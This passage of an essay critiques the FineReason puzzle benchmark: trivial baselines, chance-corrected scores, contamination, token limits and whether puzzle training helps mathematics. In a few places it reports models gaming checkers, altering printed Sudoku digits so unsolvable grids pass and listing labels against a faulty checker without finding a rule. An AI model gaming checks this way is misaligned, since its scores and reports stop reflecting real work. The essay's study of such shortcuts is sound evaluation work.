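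Puzzle benchmarks could catch cheating in the same way. If a finished grid passes for an unsolvable Sudoku, the model must have changed a printed digit, and the checker must have failed to compare the grid with the original. In the October 2026 runs, a few of the wrong answers changed a printed digit even though the puzzle had a solution.

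## What a score shows about reasoning

A model that passes an impossible task must have cheated, because no honest answer could pass. On an ordinary question, a model can earn the same mark by planning ahead or by taking a shortcut. Chen and colleagues describe FineReason as "a more accurate reflection of LLMs' reasoning capabilities". One way to test that claim is to work out what a program that does no reasoning would score on the same questions.

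### Always answering "unsolvable"

The published results list 50% as the random score for the yes-or-no question in all four puzzles. That baseline is far too low for the grid puzzles, which have 94 solvable states and 406 unsolvable ones, because always answering "unsolvable" scores 81.2%. All four general-purpose models scored well below 81.2%, and o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking beat it by less than eight points.

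The published recall and precision make it possible to calculate how many states of each kind a model classified correctly, which accuracy alone doesn't show. o1's recall of 93.8% means it identified 381 of the 406 unsolvable states. Its precision of 92.5% means it answered "unsolvable" about 412 times, so 31 of those answers were wrong and it classified the other 63 solvable states correctly. The total is 444 correct answers out of 500, or 88.8%, which matches the published accuracy.

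Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on unsolvable states and its accuracy on solvable ones. With D for the detection rate and F for the false abstention rate, as before, it is

(D + 1 − F) / 2.

A program that always gives the same answer scores 50%, whatever the mix of states. The models' accuracy figures in the table are as published, and all the other figures are calculated from the published tables. Qwen2.5 is missing because the published tables don't include its recall and precision on these puzzles.

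| Answers from | Accuracy | Unsolvable states right (of 406) | Solvable states right (of 94) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsolvable" | 81.2% | 406 | 0 | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.6% | 160 | 53 | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 194 | 68 | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.4% | 99 | 88 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89.0% | 372 | 73 | 84.6% |
| o1 | 88.8% | 381 | 63 | 80.4% |

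Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest accuracy, but it was better than GPT-3.5 at telling solvable states from unsolvable ones. Its accuracy was low because it tended to answer "solvable", and four in five of the test states were unsolvable. The top two models had nearly equal accuracy but differed by about four points in how well they told the states apart. That gap comes mostly from ten solvable states, so it could easily be chance.

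The same arithmetic reveals a small discrepancy in graph colouring. The published recall for o1, 93.1%, is impossible with 250 unsolvable states, because 232 right answers would give 92.8% and 233 would give 93.2%. All six models' recalls fit 248 unsolvable states. The difference is harmless, but publishing the raw counts would have avoided it.

D − F is also called the Youden index. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty checkers in AI training, uses it to measure how much information a checker's verdicts carry, with zero meaning none.

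### Copying the previous position

The next-move question has an easier shortcut. At an unsolvable position, the right answer is the previous position, which is already in the prompt. A program can therefore copy that position when the label is "unsolvable" and give any answer when the label is "solvable".

The second column below is calculated from the published numbers of solvable and unsolvable states, assuming both questions use the same mix.

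| Puzzle | Copying rule | o1 | Best of the other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 50% | 70.2% | 48.8% |
| Graph colouring | 50% | 65.0% | 49.4% |
| Game of 24 | 50% | 86.6% | 54.6% |
| Grid puzzles | 81% | 77.6% | 51.4% |

In Sudoku and graph colouring, copying beats every model except o1, and in the grid puzzles it beats o1 too. A slightly longer program could also use the recorded dead end to find the right digit by elimination at solvable Sudoku positions. Together, these two rules correctly answer all six printed Sudoku next-move prompts without lookahead, though they would do worse on emptier grids.

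The scores don't show that the models reason worse than a copying program, because the program's author knows the marking convention, while the models had to guess it from a prompt that asks for "progress toward a valid solution". Some of them probably failed to guess it. Chen and colleagues say that o1 "correctly backtracks" in the printed sibling example, which still scored zero. But GPT-3.5's printed failure to backtrack would be wrong under any sensible convention.

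A tester could separate the two explanations by adding one sentence to the prompt: "If the current position is unsolvable, return the previous position." Any improvement would come from knowing the convention. However, half of the test would then measure copying, so it would be better to report scores on solvable positions separately. For unsolvable positions, the tester could leave out the earlier positions and ask which entry made the position unsolvable.

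Newer models also do much better when copying is enough. In *EnvSimBench* (2026), a model simulates an environment and reports its state after each action. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, took the test with reasoning switched on. They reported the state correctly 99% to 100% of the time when the action left it unchanged, but 19% to 25% of the time when the action changed it. Their overall scores, 39% to 43.5%, don't show this difference.

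### What chance would earn on a move

Chen and colleagues give no random score for the next-move question. A single figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because the share of right moves varies so much from one position to another. The usual correction for an item on which a guesser succeeds with probability c and a model with probability p is

(p − c) / (1 − c).

A guesser scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The result depends on what the guesser knows, as two of the printed positions show: the Sudoku grid with ten correct fills, assuming the checker accepts a digit in any cell, and 14, 12, 12 in the Game of 24. All figures are calculated from the printed prompts.

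| How the guesser chooses | Sudoku grid | 14, 12, 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Any move the prompt allows | 10 of 161 (6%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Any forward move that breaks no rule | 10 of 11 (91%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| The same, avoiding the recorded dead end | 10 of 10 (100%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |

A model that answers each question correctly 95% of the time would have a corrected score of 0.94 on the Game of 24 position and 0.45 on the Sudoku grid, measured against a guesser that only obeys the rules. If the guesser also avoids the recorded dead end, the Sudoku score is undefined because the calculation divides by zero. A model can get the Sudoku item right every time by checking the rows, columns and boxes, so a right answer is not evidence of planning.

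A test's builder can calculate c for every item and publish the average, as Kokel and colleagues did for their next-action question.

The correction also changes the "execution gap" that Chen and colleagues saw between judging positions and choosing moves. In Sudoku, a random choice among the permitted moves would be right less than 6% of the time, by calculation. After correction, GPT-4o's 52.4% on judging positions becomes 0.05, while its 38.8% on choosing moves becomes at least 0.35. The corrected scores for o1 are 0.62 on judging positions and about 0.68 on choosing moves. The gap reverses for all six models.

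In the Game of 24, most of the gap between judging positions and choosing moves remains after the correction. GPT-4o's corrected score for judging positions is 0.65, and its score for moves is at most 0.23. But if the copying rule is the baseline, o1's corrected score for Sudoku moves drops to 0.40 and every other model's is negative. Determining which skill is weaker therefore requires first deciding what a model could do without reasoning.

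### Controls for luck, rule checking and memory

Even a high corrected score can't show how a model found its answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that if a test is meant to reward valid reasoning, a right answer reached by flawed steps is a false positive. They describe a benchmark in which models should work out a logical rule from examples, but the checker scores only the model's label for each example. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model trained against that checker listed the labels without finding a rule.

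The best protection against guessing is a position where several moves look fine but only one works. In Sudoku, a tester could choose a cell where two or three digits fit the row, column and box, and ask for the right one. A solver can find such cells automatically. A model that only checks the rules and guesses among the legal digits would get about half of the two-digit cells right, and a third of the three-digit ones. The prompt must not include a recorded dead end in that cell, since that would rule out one of the digits.

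Follow-up questions make a lucky guess even less likely to succeed. Mannem and colleagues have the model predict one state after another until it reaches the goal, breaks a rule, produces unreadable output or runs out of moves. Starting from 14, 12 and 12, a guesser has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing 14 − 12 and then a 1 in 6 chance of multiplying the resulting 2 by the remaining 12, so the chance of doing both is 1 in 60. When the answer is "unsolvable", the tester can ask for the reason. For the Sudoku grid with the wrong 1, a model that has looked ahead can name a cell with no possible digit left, such as the one below the 1.

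A model may also score well by remembering solutions. FineReason's Sudokus and Games of 24 come from public collections, so a model may have been trained on some of them and their solutions. Using new puzzles prevents this. For *TopoBench*, Maniparambil and colleagues generated 900 puzzles and removed duplicates within each set. *PetriBench* (2026) generates its questions from Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules, so researchers can always generate new questions.

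A model can use a remembered method on a new puzzle, such as working through a depth-first search in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues told models not to program because they wanted to exclude memorised code. But carrying out a search correctly on an unfamiliar position is a real planning skill, even if the model learned the procedure from a textbook. An average score doesn't show whether that skill extends beyond that kind of puzzle. As PetriBench's questions get harder, models differ more in which tasks they do well, and the average hides this.

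Another useful control is to switch reasoning off. In Pencil Puzzle Bench, Waugh reports that GPT-5.2 improved 81-fold, from one solved puzzle with no reasoning to 81 at maximum effort. The ratio is imprecise because its baseline is a single solved puzzle, but it shows that the model could hardly ever solve these puzzles without reasoning. If a model could answer many of FineReason's next-move questions with reasoning switched off, those questions would probably not require much lookahead.

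The obvious flaws in a model's written reasoning aren't always the harmful ones. For *TopoBench*, Maniparambil and colleagues had a language model classify the errors in 750 pieces of reasoning, then planted the same errors in partial solutions to measure their effect on accuracy. Repeating the same reasoning was among the most common patterns but had no measurable effect. Forgetting a rule appeared in only 2% to 7% of the reasoning but was among the most damaging errors.

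A score can also understate how well a model reasons. On hard Bridges puzzles, accuracy rose by 10% when a program kept track of the board and reported which islands still needed bridges. Layouts that split every row into the same number of tokens also improved results on most of the puzzles. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is reading the constraints off the grid, not reasoning about them. A model may likewise score low on Sudoku because it misread a list of 81 numbers.

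### Does practice on puzzles improve mathematics?

If these questions exercise reasoning, training on them might help with other problems. Chen and colleagues tested this by training two small models, the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. They used 10,000 questions about Sudoku, graph colouring and the Game of 24, plus 15,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a popular mathematics training set. The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that a checker scores above the average for that question.

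In the main comparison, one copy of each model was trained on 2,000 mathematics samples, and another on 2,000 samples split evenly between mathematics and puzzles. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 65.5% | 45.6% |
| 1.5B | mathematics only | 73.6% | 51.1% |
| 1.5B | mathematics and puzzles | 76.1% | 53.1% |
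| 7B | none | 79.7% | 63.2% |
| 7B | mathematics only | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| 7B | mathematics and puzzles | 87.4% | 71.4% |

A strength of the design is that the mixed copies did better at mathematics despite being trained on half as many mathematics problems as the others. In larger runs with the 1.5B model, a mixture with 20% puzzles consistently outscored pure mathematics from 5,000 samples on, and reached 81.3% on GSM8K with about 12,500. That consistency is hard to attribute to one lucky run. Adding puzzles to training on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also raised MMLU scores by 3 to 4 points.

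The size of the benefit is less certain. The 7B model gained 5.1 points on GSM8K but only 0.7 on MATH, which works out to about 35 of 5,000 problems and could be chance. The smaller model solved a net 97 more MATH problems, 89 of them at the two hardest levels (calculated from the published counts). Chen and colleagues take this concentration on hard problems as a sign that the model had learned to reflect and correct itself.

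### The token limit and other explanations

To save computing power, Chen and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens in both training and the final tests. These models normally reason at much greater length. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists 32,768 tokens as the limit in the models' original tests on competition mathematics. A model that runs out of tokens before it states an answer gets no credit, so training could raise its score just by teaching it to finish in time.

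Chen and colleagues found that, among the problems the model got right only after mixed training, about 60% of the answers had longer reasoning than before, so brevity can't explain most of the gain. They also read 20 of these answers and found more checking. In one, the model first counted a letter C in the word TEPEE, then noticed that the word has no C and left it out. This is self-correction, but of an error that the model had just introduced. Testing the trained models again with the full 32,768 tokens would show how much of the gain depends on the token limit.

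The share of unsolvable positions raises another doubt. When Chen and colleagues increased it from 20% of the puzzle data to 50% and then 80%, the 1.5B model's GSM8K score rose from 74.8% to 76.1% and then 77.4%. They suggest that dead ends teach a model to revise its strategy. But with 80% unsolvable positions, a model can earn most of the reward by answering "unsolvable" every time and copying the previous position. The mixture that produced the highest GSM8K score therefore also gave the most reward for shortcuts. The trained models' puzzle scores might show whether they learned these shortcuts, but Chen and colleagues report only the scores on mathematics and MMLU.

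Even random rewards sometimes improve a model's performance in mathematics, so rewarding a shortcut could too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards noticeably raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while Llama 3.1 8B gained little or got worse. DeepSeek made its 7B model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the finding may be relevant here.

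One explanation for the effect, suggested by the title of *Reasoning or Memorization?*, is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a small gain on LiveMathBench, which it treats as uncontaminated. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and the paper suggests that it had only learned the expected answer format. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards can also reinforce useful behaviour that the model could already produce. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting results in this field to how well a model already suits the task.

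None of this fully explains FineReason's result. The copies trained only on mathematics also received rewards, so any general benefit from rewards should have helped them too. The puzzles would need to have brought out something the mathematics problems did not, such as the habit of ending with an answer in a fixed format.

The results may also reflect random variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested versions of DeepSeek's distilled models that had been trained further with rewards, the same kind of training that Chen and colleagues used, and found little or no statistically significant improvement. On small test sets, a single model's score varied by 5 to 15 points between runs. GSM8K and MATH are much larger, so the scores should be steadier, but Chen and colleagues publish only one score for each condition. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on such training and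 found that most had understated how good the models were beforehand. In quite a few cases, the original model, when tested properly, did better than the trained one.

### Later experiments with puzzle training

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 examples from one of four fields and tested it on MATH-500. Training on mathematics raised the score by 25.7 points, logic problems by 24.2, science questions by 20.8 and puzzles by 18.2. Yang and colleagues suspect that all four helped because the model had already been trained on plenty of mathematics, and almost any further practice made it better at using what it had learned.

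In one experiment, a model trained on mathematics alone scored 82.8%, compared with 79.7% when it trained on puzzles first and 78.8% when it trained on them afterwards. This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, who mixed the two kinds of problem and used questions about single positions, but it does show that adding puzzles doesn't always help.

The strongest evidence that skills transfer comes from an experiment with no mathematics in the added training. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) argue that when a training mixture contains mathematics, it is hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the puzzles. They trained a 7B model only on Bridges, Undead and two other puzzles, then gave it 32 attempts at each of the 100 very hard mathematics problems in OlymMATH-Hard.

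The untrained model solved 16% of the problems at least once. Training it to imitate a stronger model's correct puzzle solutions raised this to 23%, and reward-based training on puzzles raised it to 29%. A version that also rewarded unusual correct solutions reached 36%. Each step adds only six or seven problems, so the individual gains are uncertain, but the total gain is substantial. Some of it may come from the stronger model's style of reasoning rather than from the puzzles.

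Their analysis complicates Chen and colleagues' explanation that puzzles teach a model to backtrack. On the mathematics problems, ordinary reward-based training cut backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08 times per answer, yet the model solved more problems, mainly by carrying out longer chains of calculation and checking. A model trained with rewards for unusual solutions regained much of the backtracking and solved still more problems. Backtracking may therefore help, but the first gain from reward-based training came while backtracking fell.

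These models were trained on whole puzzles, so the results can't show whether training on questions about solvability has any special value. A researcher could test this by repeating Chen and colleagues' mixed training with three kinds of puzzle data: the original questions, the same questions with random rewards, and questions without the shortcuts. Each version would need several training runs and a token limit high enough for the model to finish. If random rewards helped just as much, the gain would not depend on getting the puzzles right. If the questions without shortcuts helped most, that would be good evidence that looking ahead in puzzles carries over to mathematics.
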